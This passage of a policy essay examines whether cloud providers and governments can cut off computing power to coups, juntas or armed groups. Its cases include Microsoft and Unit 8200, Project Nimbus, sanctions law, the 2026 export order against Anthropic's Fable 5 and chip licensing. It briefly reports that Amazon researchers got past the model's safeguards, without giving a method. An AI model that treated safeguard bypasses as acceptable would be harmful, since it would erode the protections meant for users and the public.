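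Microsoft opened a review on 15 August. On 25 September, its president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the company had disabled a set of services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. To respect customer privacy, Microsoft did not look at the ministry's content and relied on its own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These showed that the ministry had been using storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's report. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose outside sources had information that Microsoft could not get under its own rules.

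That account of what Microsoft could have known is only partly convincing. +972 Magazine reported that Microsoft engineers had worked with the unit every day, and that some were former members of it. One intelligence source said that nobody had told the Microsoft staff exactly what the files were, but that anyone could have worked it out, since the unit had said they were audio and had filled its own servers. So some employees probably had good grounds for suspicion years before the company acted. Microsoft also had reason not to ask, because it had estimated in 2023 that the partnership would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

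By September 2025, Microsoft was under pressure from employees, who had disrupted its events and protested at its headquarters, and from 60 investors, who had demanded a review of how it checks customers for misuse. The cutoff came 50 days after the article, although Microsoft can close an account in minutes.

Ynetnews, again relaying the Guardian, reported that the Israeli unit used the time to move the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the article, and that they might be going to AWS. Neither Amazon nor the army answered questions about this. Moving 8,000 terabytes in a week would take a steady 100 gigabits per second or so, which is fast but within reach of a large cloud customer. At that speed, moving the weights of a trillion-parameter model, about 2 terabytes, would take under three minutes.

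The cutoff was narrow. Smith stressed that it did not affect Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel. Unit 8200 lost large-scale storage and AI tools for analysing its data, but Microsoft remained a major supplier to the army, according to Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services*. The newspaper expected intelligence analysis to become temporarily less efficient, and cited analysts who thought the loss was unlikely to paralyse the unit.

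Israeli military officials went further and said there was no operational damage. According to *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025), they anonymously told Israeli news outlets that the unit had expected the move and had backed up its data. They had an interest in saying so, and nobody outside the army has been able to check. Backing up recordings also doesn't replace the machines that search and transcribe them. The unit probably lost some capacity for a while and kept nearly all its data.

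Microsoft knew who its customer was and could end the service at will, but it closed part of the account only after a leak, a newspaper report and weeks of public anger. A conspiracy that kept its purpose secret for a few months would probably have nothing to fear from its cloud provider. In an open coup, the provider would know what was happening without a leak, but it might not dare to act, because a group that was winning would be dangerous to offend.

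Yotam Berger, a legal scholar at Stanford, sees private companies' ability to switch off surveillance as a useful check. Courts tend to defer to governments on national security, and he doubts security agencies will police themselves. He also raises a problem of scope, since a company that objects to mass surveillance on its cloud might equally be expected to object when the same agency uses Word or Windows for it. He suggests lawmakers may want a say in such decisions, though he worries they could act hastily.

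Berger also warns that each cutoff may make later ones less effective, because security agencies that see a supplier cut off a customer will try to depend less on suppliers, particularly foreign ones. Israel Hayom drew the same lesson from the case and linked it to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's call for self-sufficiency in security industries. A government planning to escape the limits on its power would have even more reason to reduce its dependence on suppliers.

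### Project Nimbus

Israel had already tried to rule out this kind of cutoff with two other providers. Project Nimbus is a contract worth about $1.2 billion under which Google and Amazon have supplied cloud services to the Israeli government since 2021. In late October 2025, the Guardian and the same two partners reported that its terms forbid the companies from restricting how Israeli agencies use the services, even if that use breaks the companies' own rules, and that they would face financial penalties and legal action if they did. Israeli finance ministry officials had said much the same in 2021, when reporters asked whether a boycott campaign could make the companies pull out.

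The report also described a secret signal. If a foreign court ordered one of the companies to hand over Israeli data and forbade it to tell Israel, the company was to pay the Israeli government an amount that encoded the foreign country's dialling code. This was apparently meant to alert Israel without breaking the letter of the gag order.

Google denied that it would evade its legal obligations and said that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern the Nimbus contract. Amazon said that it had no process for getting around its duty of confidentiality when it receives a binding order. These replies don't settle whether either company could suspend an Israeli agency, because Google's terms might apply to Nimbus in a modified form that leaves out the right to suspend, and Amazon's answer was about disclosing data. It is hard to say more without the full contract.

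If the reports are right, moving the recordings from Microsoft to AWS would have placed them with a supplier that, unlike Microsoft, had signed away its right to object. Microsoft had also bid for Nimbus, and the Guardian's sources said its refusal to accept some of Israel's demands had hurt its bid. Governments with enough money can choose between providers on this basis. Israel reportedly bought a promise that Amazon would not act on its own judgement, but Amazon would still have had the technical means to suspend the account, and a binding order from the US government would presumably override the contract.

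Providers have other reasons to avoid acting alone. They can lose far more revenue than the account itself brings in, and their staff and data centers in the customer's country are exposed to reprisals. The customer may also be their own government, as in Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its models. A hyperscaler therefore loses far more by closing a large state's account than by closing a small armed movement's.

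### Know-your-customer rules for compute

Know-your-customer rules require banks to verify who their clients are and report suspicious dealings. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed similar rules for cloud companies in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Under their proposal, the US government would set a threshold of compute, adjust it as technology changed, and require providers to identify customers above it, keep records and report the high-risk ones.

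*Governing Through the Cloud*, which Heim and Egan wrote with six others the following year, proposed a larger role for providers. Besides enforcing rules, providers would protect the models and data on their machines, keep records that governments could consult, and verify what customers claimed about their work. Heim, Egan and their co-authors thought providers could recognise a large training run without reading the customer's data, using information they already collect, such as the number of chips and the hours they run. They were less sure this would work for customers who split their work between providers.

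Both proposals address a real gap in how providers check customers. The AWS customer agreement requires only a valid email address and a valid form of payment to open an account, though in practice anyone who wants a thousand accelerators will have to talk to a salesperson. A criminal network or an armed movement renting through a front company could well convince that salesperson it was a legitimate customer. Banking-style checks would make this harder.

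Governments have adopted little of it. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, and to report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal in January 2025, and by the end of that year the department had not issued a final rule. California's legislature went further in 2024 by passing SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a very large model, and to be able to shut down those customers' resources promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and the frontier AI law that California passed in 2025 does not include these requirements.

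The export rule of 16 November 2026 comes closest to the original idea. Sellers of advanced chips have to find out where a data center's customers are based to know whether they need a licence. But the rule doesn't require anyone to ask what the customers are doing, and it doesn't affect a group based outside the countries it names.

Identity checks would not have helped in the Unit 8200 case, and they would do little against a president or a general who rents compute openly in the state's name. The thresholds are also poorly suited to catching power seekers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required reporting for models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. A group with 2,500 H100-equivalents, the smallest order considered earlier, would need about 15 months of non-stop training to reach that threshold. A group that used a finished model instead would not come near it, because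 it counts only training.

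## Can a government order a provider to stop serving someone?

A government can order a provider to stop serving someone if the provider falls under its law. A company that prefers not to judge its customers, as Microsoft did for years with Unit 8200, has much less choice once an official orders it to stop. The United States can do this mainly through sanctions, run by the Treasury Department, and export controls, run by the Commerce Department. Either can take effect the day an official signs the order. The European Union has its own sanctions, which bind American cloud companies in their European business.

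### Who signs, and why companies obey

American sanctions rest mostly on a 1977 law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The president declares a national emergency over a foreign threat and signs an order that names targets or sets criteria for choosing them. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) then adds names to a public list. Americans and American companies may not deal with anyone on the list without a licence, and renting out a server counts as dealing. The ban also covers any company at least half owned by listed people, including some front companies that aren't on the list themselves.

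Export controls apply to things, and the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the list of what needs a licence. BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular item or destination. The company must then stop those exports until it gets a licence, which Commerce may refuse.

In the EU, all 27 governments must agree before the Council sanctions anyone, but the regulation then applies directly in every member state. An asset freeze forbids companies to give a sanctioned person money or "economic resources", a term broad enough that software companies may worry it covers their services. In October 2025 the EU also banned European companies from supplying AI services and high-performance computing to the Russian government and companies based in Russia.

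| | US sanctions | US export-control letter | EU sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The president, then OFAC | The Commerce Secretary or BIS | The Council, unanimously |
| Notice due | None | None | None beyond publication |
| Heaviest penalties | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine; civil fines of up to twice the value of the deal | The same | National law sets them, but must allow at least five years in prison for serious cases and, for companies, fines of at least 5% of turnover or €40 million |
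| Who can review it | Federal courts, mainly on OFAC's own record | Federal courts, on narrow grounds | The EU's General Court |

The American civil fines apply even to a company that didn't know it was breaking the law. Microsoft paid the Treasury about $3 million in 2023 because its software and services had reached blocked customers, mostly in Russia, often through resellers. That is a trivial sum for Microsoft, but the French bank BNP Paribas paid almost $9 billion in 2014 for moving money for Sudan, Iran and Cuba. Because penalties can be that large, lawyers usually advise a company to stop service before asking for clarification.

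How quickly a government acts depends mostly on politics. After the army seized power in Myanmar on 1 February 2021, President Biden signed a sanctions order on 10 February, and the Treasury listed the coup's leaders the next day. The EU took until 22 March. The coup was over in a morning, so these sanctions came far too late to influence it, but they could still make governing harder afterwards. Governments can also prepare sanctions in advance. The United States had sanctions on several large Russian banks ready before the invasion of Ukraine and imposed them the day it began.

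IEEPA and export controls don't fit a domestic group well, because IEEPA requires a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad and export controls concern transfers to foreigners. Against Americans plotting at home, the government would normally need a judge's warrant to seize accounts or servers. These tools, the quickest available, therefore work best against foreign rulers and armed movements or criminal networks abroad.

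### What courts have done

Judges have blocked an order of this kind before it took effect. In September 2020, the Commerce Department, acting on an IEEPA order from President Trump, told American companies to stop hosting the video app TikTok from 12 November. A federal judge in Pennsylvania blocked the hosting ban on 30 October, because IEEPA doesn't let a president restrict the exchange of informational materials such as films and photographs. A group that used rented AI to write and publish propaganda might try the same argument, although it is very unclear whether a court would treat computing power as information.

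Congress then passed its own law against TikTok in 2024, with fines of up to $5,000 per user for companies that kept hosting the app. The Supreme Court upheld it on 17 January 2025, and TikTok shut down in the US the following evening. Service resumed about 14 hours later, after President-elect Trump promised that TikTok's suppliers would not face penalties. The law had not changed, and the companies stopped and restarted the service based on whether they expected Trump to enforce it.

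Courts can also examine the government's reasons. In early 2026, Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth declared the AI developer Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the record the government produced to support that decision "slim". A company on the sanctions list can similarly ask a court to review OFAC's file. Export-control letters are much harder to challenge this way, because Congress exempted those decisions from the law that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger has to show that Commerce went beyond its powers or violated the Constitution.

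### Three sanctions cases

The three best-known cases all involved Microsoft and mostly concerned email and office software. None involved AI accelerators, but a provider can close an account for rented chips just as easily.

| Customer | Trigger | Time to cutoff | What stopped | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam Trade Bank | US sanctions on its Russian parent, Alfa-Bank, 6 April 2022 | Days | Email and other services the bank worked on | None before it went bankrupt on 22 April |
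| Karim Khan, prosecutor of the International Criminal Court | US sanctions, February 2025 | Three months at most | One official's email | None reported; he moved to a Swiss provider |
| Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner | EU sanctions, 18 July 2025 | Four days | Email, Teams and access to company data | About eight days after the cutoff |

Amsterdam Trade Bank was a Dutch bank under Dutch supervision, and by most accounts it could still have paid its savers. But it couldn't operate after its American suppliers stopped serving it, because it could no longer use its own systems. The case also shows how slowly courts work compared with suppliers. Two of Alfa's main shareholders, Petr Aven and Mikhail Fridman, challenged separate EU sanctions against them, and the General Court annulled the first round for lack of evidence in April 2024, two years after the bank failed.

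It is less clear what happened at the court in The Hague. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and switched to Proton Mail. Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection" of the sanctioned official, and that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court itself. That leaves open whether Microsoft closed the mailbox or the court removed Khan to protect everyone else's accounts. Either way, the sanctions led to Khan losing his mailbox while the court kept its services. The court didn't count on keeping them if this happened again, and by the end of October 2025 it was planning to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German package.

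In April 2025, shortly before the story broke, Microsoft promised European governments that it would go to court against any order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. The promise seems to concern whole services, so it would give little assurance to a single customer on a sanctions list.

Microsoft cut off Nayara, an Indian refiner 49% owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU sanctioned it to reduce Russia's oil income, even though EU law doesn't govern an Indian refinery or, outside Europe, an American software company. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court on 28 July and accused Microsoft of acting on its own reading of European sanctions. Microsoft restored the service within about two days, although the sanctions had not changed. Microsoft probably had more freedom than it first assumed, but it also had staff, customers and a court date in India. A ruler whose country matters to a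 provider could put similar pressure on it.

### The order of 12 June 2026

In June 2026, an export-control order covered a leading AI model for the first time. Anthropic had released two versions of the model on 9 June. It released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems, and Claude Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards against misuse, to the public.

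On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had got around Fable's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and one of the two main owners of the machines it runs on. The case for a cutoff depends on a supplier noticing a problem and telling a government that has the power to act. Amazon did so here, but in the Unit 8200 affair this did not happen until journalists intervened.

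Officials tried for hours on the Friday morning to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government then called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unexplained "national security threat". Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) also reports the 90-minute deadline and attributes it to a source familiar with Anthropic, so both accounts of the deadline come from the company's side.

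The phone call did not end access to the models, which were still running when the deadline would have passed. Anthropic received a signed directive at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had addressed the letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter, says that until further notice Anthropic needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign destination or any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not say why the restrictions were necessary.

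Anthropic's technical staff met officials at Commerce the following Monday. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote again and allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that these partners included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July. In exchange, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, Anthropic promised to search for security problems and fix them, to help write standards for later models, and to tell the government about malicious activity.

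Whether the danger justified any of this is in dispute. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same software flaws as Fable had in Amazon's test. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. Katie Moussouris, a security executive, told Axios that the government's response seemed badly out of proportion. Anthropic has an obvious interest in showing that the response was excessive, and Anthropic showed Moussouris the Amazon report. The government has never published its own evidence. Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) warned a few days into the affair that almost everything known about it was secondhand.

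The case is stronger evidence of how quickly an order can take effect than of whether a government can cut off compute. Lutnick's letter stopped a model, but Anthropic's rented accelerators kept running. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so a group that relied on Fable could have switched to a weaker model the same evening. A group running its own copy of another model's weights on rented machines would not have been affected.

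### How a ban on foreigners reached everyone

Lutnick's letter restricted only foreigners, but Americans lost access too because of an old idea in export law called the deemed export. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. For example, letting an Indian engineer read controlled chip designs in a California office counts as exporting them to India. Citizens, permanent residents and refugees don't count as foreigners for this purpose.

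The order applied to users based on their legal status, not their location, so Anthropic could not comply just by blocking internet addresses outside the US. It had no reliable way to check every user's status in real time. Many people also reach the model through other companies' software, where Anthropic sees only the business account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to trace every internal tool that might pass a foreign employee's request to the models. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Because the order was already in force and carried penalties for any mistake, the company switched the models off for everybody.

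A cloud provider ordered to cut off one named tenant doesn't have this problem, because it can close that tenant's account and leave the others alone. The June case is a guide to broader orders against a nationality or a type of user. Such an order might catch a group that hides behind front companies, which a named order would miss, but it would also cut off hospitals, banks and everyone else the provider can't tell apart from the group. Officials would presumably hesitate longer before signing a broad order.

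The legal basis was also thin. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The lawyers thought the government had some factual reason to worry about foreign spies, but they knew of no precedent for using that rule to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. Commerce had also never controlled an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code.

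Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company and a customer, sued on 23 June because its Canadian developers had lost access to Fable. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* quotes its complaint that Anthropic had "complied with the government's command under threat of enforcement consequences". Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide. If so, the question of whether the order was lawful could stay open until the government issues another. Hoefer worries that a series of such orders will become a system of rules that nobody ever debated. One person told Axios that a "de-facto licensing regime" already existed, since no company would want to cross the White House.

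### Renting a chip has not been an export

Lutnick's letter also conflicted with what his own department had told companies for years. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software or computers over a network is not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Cloud companies built their business on this reading. Under it, the US could forbid Nvidia to sell accelerators to a Chinese company while that company legally rented identical ones in another country, as ByteDance has done in Malaysia.

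Congress has tried to close this gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 (Introl, *BIS Export Policy Shift*). The bill would let Commerce require a licence for remote access to equipment if it determined that the use of the equipment could pose a serious risk to American national security or foreign policy (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). BIS could then license the renting of computing power directly, wherever the chips are. Congress's description of the bill mentions "foreign adversaries", so a ruler in a friendly or neutral country might well fall outside it.

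The Senate had not passed the bill by early December 2026. If it doesn't pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill lapses and its sponsors have to start again. Similar language may still pass as part of the annual defence bill. On 4 December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to that bill, including provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in data centers abroad. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one.

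BIS's rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) unusually described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that the administration was divided. The rule mostly works through licences for the hardware, including a new one when the use of chips already abroad changes. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), data centers that already serve Chinese and other restricted companies above the limit of about 750 H100s have 90 days to get a licence. That gives them until mid-February 2027, whereas Anthropic had one evening.

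The rule may not survive a challenge. WilmerHale points out that BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it lacked this power, and then claimed much of the power without the act. The rule also has large gaps. Most of the world's governments fall outside it, and because the licence requirement applies to sending chips abroad, it doesn't seem to cover a Chinese company that rents them in Virginia.

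These gaps matter less than they appear to for a group that the US government has already sanctioned, because sanctions have always covered services. Once OFAC lists a junta, no American provider may rent it chips, even if the export rules don't count the rental as an export. The gaps matter more for groups that the US hasn't yet sanctioned, and for foreign providers that use Nvidia hardware. Sanctions bind those providers less directly, and the US's main leverage over them is their supply of chips.

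### Why one country has this power, and its limits

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue in "Weaponized Interdependence" (*International Security*, 2019) that global networks for money, data and goods grow around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by connecting where everyone else already is. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information from everything that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut others off from the network, which they call the chokepoint effect.

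Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between banks. The US Treasury began reading SWIFT data after the attacks of September 2001 to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under American pressure, the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. A state with a hub on its soil also needs laws and agencies that can make the hub obey. In 2019, Farrell and Newman thought the US had these for watching the internet but not for cutting foreigners off from it. It was therefore significant when, in June 2026, the Commerce Department sent a letter that turned an American company's online service into a chokepoint, using a power it had never used that way.

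Compute fits the theory well when it comes to cutting off access, because a few American companies own most of it, but less well when it comes to surveillance. A SWIFT message includes the sender, recipient and amount, which is most of what an investigator wants to know, while a cloud bill contains far less useful information. American law can require a US provider to hand over data it holds in any country, but customers can encrypt that data, and an agency has to suspect a customer before it asks. The government can probably cut off almost any customer it identifies, but it will often not know which customers to cut off.

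Eugene Gholz and Llewelyn Hughes question how much power chokepoints give. They studied China's reported halt to exports of rare earth metals to Japan in 2010, when China produced nearly all of the world's supply. Prices soared, but buyers used less, found other sources and got around the controls, so the damage was smaller and shorter than the structure of the supply network would have suggested. This objection applies only partly to compute, because new factories for advanced chips take years to build. But a group that needs only a thousand accelerators can find dozens of suppliers, so chokepoints are of little use at that scale.

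Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021 that Washington used sanctions too readily, given how rarely they make a government change its behaviour. His argument is strong for diplomacy but weaker for cutoffs, because an outsider that cuts off a junta's AI only has to make governing harder while the cutoff lasts, without persuading the junta of anything.

Farrell and Newman expected that using a hub heavily for coercion would push others away from it, and the International Criminal Court's change of software is a small example. Their theory gives less attention to the companies that own the hubs, which have a lot of influence over the laws that bind them. In 2025, according to Eastland, Nvidia led a lobbying effort, supported by the White House, that removed a bill on chip exports from that year's defence package. Companies also decide how to read a sanctions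 list, as Microsoft did twice in two weeks with Nayara. Whoever holds office in Washington decides when to sign an order, so this power is reassuring only if that person is not the one seeking power.

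## Can export controls stop chips already installed abroad?

An export control cannot switch off a chip that is already running in another country. It can stop the owner from getting more chips, spare parts and some software, and it can make certain uses of the chip illegal, but the chip keeps working until someone with access turns it off. Lutnick's letter took Fable offline in an evening because Anthropic was running the service itself, under American law. A ruler who has bought accelerators and installed them at home can keep running them without the seller's help.

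### What a licence covers

American export law covers exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. Mondaq's *New Data Center Validated End User Program* (2024) defines an export as sending an item out of the US, a re-export as sending it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer as a change of user or purpose within the same country. The law also covers software and technical information for controlled chips, so Nvidia can need a licence to send some updates or give detailed help with a repair.

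Export controls apply to a chip for its whole life, even after a foreign company has built it into its own server. But they work by making it an offence to move or use the chip without permission. BIS, which enforces them, has no connection to the machine, so it cannot switch the chip off remotely.

BIS greatly broadened what counts as a transfer in its remote-access rule of November 2026. As WilmerHale points out, the bureau now treats a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as an in-country transfer, even if the chips never move. If a data center in Thailand installed 10,000 accelerators for local customers and later rents 2,000 of them to a Chinese company, the operator needs a new licence, even if it is American or another firm imported the chips. Splitting the 2,000 between two buildings doesn't avoid the requirement, because BIS adds together sites that work as a single pool,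 according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The bureau also claims that some of these rentals were illegal all along. A 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyers' commentary, BIS now reads that phrase as having always covered chips that a Chinese company rents abroad. Operators could therefore have been breaking the law for three years without knowing it.

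An operator that ignores the November rule risks losing future shipments, and Commerce can put the people involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them, as Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports. These penalties are a serious threat to a cloud company that plans to buy next year's chips, but matter much less to a ruler who already has enough chips and expects sanctions anyway. The rule also wouldn't apply to a junta outside the listed countries that used its own accelerators at home.

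BIS has tried to forbid the use of particular chips. In May 2025 it warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend accelerators "risks violating" American export law, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), but Chinese companies went on using them.

Controlling maintenance can be more effective if the hardware needs a lot of it. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print circuits onto silicon, and its own engineers maintain many of them at customers' factories. An earlier draft of the Match Act, one of the three chip bills attached to this year's defence package, would have stopped ASML from servicing certain machines already sold to China. Eastland reports that the December version only requires ASML to ask for American permission. Accelerators need much less outside help, since a data center's own technicians can replace a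 failed one if they have a spare.

A data center's owner can do more than export licensing can to cut off access to chips already installed abroad. In April 2026 the owner of a Malaysian data center ended its contract with Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation over Nvidia chips, and reassigned 68.4 megawatts of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. That is enough power for roughly 50,000 H100s. Seven months later, BIS had still not put Megaspeed on the Entity List.

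### The July 2026 rule on the United Arab Emirates

The US keeps control over advanced chip exports even when it decides to trust a country, as it has with the UAE. On 10 July 2026, BIS changed the terms for sending chips there, including to the new Abu Dhabi campus, in the Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. The rule moved the UAE into a group made up mostly of close American allies, but advanced AI chips still need a licence unless the recipient is on an approved list.

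| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces | No licence needed |
| G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed |
| Everyone else, including state-owned companies and government contractors | Licence needed |

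Both the buyer and every end user must be on the list, as Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) stress in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, a memo from the law firm Skadden. A listed recipient still needs a licence if the chips are for a forbidden purpose or customer, because the end-use controls continue to apply.

US export controls on chips already installed abroad mostly target weapons programmes, hostile military intelligence services and Chinese companies. They probably wouldn't cover a faction in Abu Dhabi that used a ministry's AI chips against its domestic rivals. The UAE's armed forces can import AI chips without a licence, and if a general took control of the forces, they would stay on the list of approved importers until BIS changed it.

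G42 and Core42 are in a weaker position because they must apply again to stay on the list if they haven't become US companies by 6 April 2027. BIS doesn't define a US company in the rule, but Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026) takes it to mean one headquartered in the US. If G42 moved its headquarters there, Washington could order it to stop serving a customer, as it can order Microsoft, and that order would apply to machines already running.

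BIS could withdraw approval in a day. It put the July rule into force immediately, four days before the official publication date, without asking for comments on a draft. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such rules, including those that take permission away, from the usual requirements of advance notice, public comment and delay. For G42 and Core42, BIS wouldn't have to write a rule, because their approval expires in April unless the bureau acts. Getting onto the list is slower, since the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide on an application, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser.

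Politics would probably slow a withdrawal more than procedure would. The two governments agreed on AI cooperation in May 2025, and BIS took another 14 months to issue the rule. BIS cited the UAE's help against Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States as reasons for the rule. A president who wanted to punish a faction in Abu Dhabi would put both at risk.

A withdrawal would stop new shipments, including chips that a customer had ordered but not received. It would also cut off American replacements and controlled software, and make it illegal for the group to hand its chips to another company in the UAE. Chips in transit might still arrive, since the November rule allowed such shipments if they were completed within 30 days. American companies would presumably close their own data centers to the group if Washington also imposed sanctions. But chips in a ministry's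 own building would keep running. BIS could try to call their continued use an unlicensed transfer, but WilmerHale doubts that Congress gave the bureau all the powers it claimed in November.

### How fast a fleet wears out

If a group with 50,000 accelerators can't replace any of them, and 5% fail each year, it would have 47,500 after one year and 45,125 after two. It would take more than 13 years to lose half.

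Few operators publish failure rates, but Meta did for part of its Llama 3 training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 H100s. Meta traced 148 to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory. At that rate, a year's GPU and memory faults would equal about 9% of the number of chips. This probably overstates permanent losses, because a restart or repair can fix some faults, and training works chips very hard. The data also cover less than two months, so they can't show how quickly chips fail when they are old.

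The table uses both rates and assumes that the world's total compute doubles every nine months, the pace Epoch AI found for quarterly sales of new compute.

| Years without replacements | Still working, 5% failing a year | Still working, 9% failing a year | World compute (start = 1) | Group's share of world compute at 5% (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 47,500 | 45,500 | 2.5 | 38 |
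| 2 | 45,125 | 41,405 | 6.3 | 14 |
| 3 | 42,869 | 37,679 | 16 | 5 |

Nearly all of the group's relative decline comes from others buying new chips. If none of its accelerators failed, its share after two years would be 16 instead of 14. Growth may well slow, but even if total compute only doubled in two years, the group's share would fall by more than half.

Whether that matters depends on what the group does with its AI. A state that uses it to break into other countries' networks or defend its own falls behind as its opponents' fleets grow. A ruler who uses it to read citizens' messages and run ministries mainly needs enough chips for a fixed amount of work, and the domestic opposition may have hardly any. Better software could let a shrinking fleet do more, if the group can still get newer models.

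Failures also affect a larger share of servers than of chips, because accelerators commonly sit eight to a server. After two years, a group that never opened its servers would have all eight chips working in only about 44% of them. Good technicians could move the working chips together and fill about 5,640 of the original 6,250 servers. A careful group could also store 5,000 spare accelerators, enough to replace every failure for two years at the 5% rate. So if a group saw a licence withdrawal coming, the withdrawal could take years to reduce its computing power.

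### ZTE

Export controls halted the main operations of ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, in little more than three weeks. ZTE pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally shipping American goods to Iran, and BIS suspended a seven-year ban on supplying it on condition that it kept to a settlement. BIS activated the ban on 15 April 2018 because ZTE had paid bonuses to employees it had promised to discipline. On 9 May, ZTE announced that its main operating activities had ceased.

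ZTE failed so fast because it was a manufacturer and needed a steady supply of parts. American companies supplied an estimated quarter or more of its components, including Qualcomm processors for its phones. The phones also used Google's software. When parts ran low, production stopped, even though ZTE still had its factories and staff.

The phones and networks ZTE had already sold kept working. Network operators worried about repairs and updates, and in early July Commerce allowed ZTE to support existing equipment for a month. The ban lasted about three months. President Trump said on 13 May that he wanted to get the company back into business, and Commerce lifted the ban on 13 July, after ZTE had replaced its board, paid a $1 billion fine and put another $400 million in escrow.

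Huawei got more time because it had stockpiled chips before the US put it on the Entity List in 2019. Its phone sales collapsed only after a wider ban cut off new processors and its stockpile ran down.

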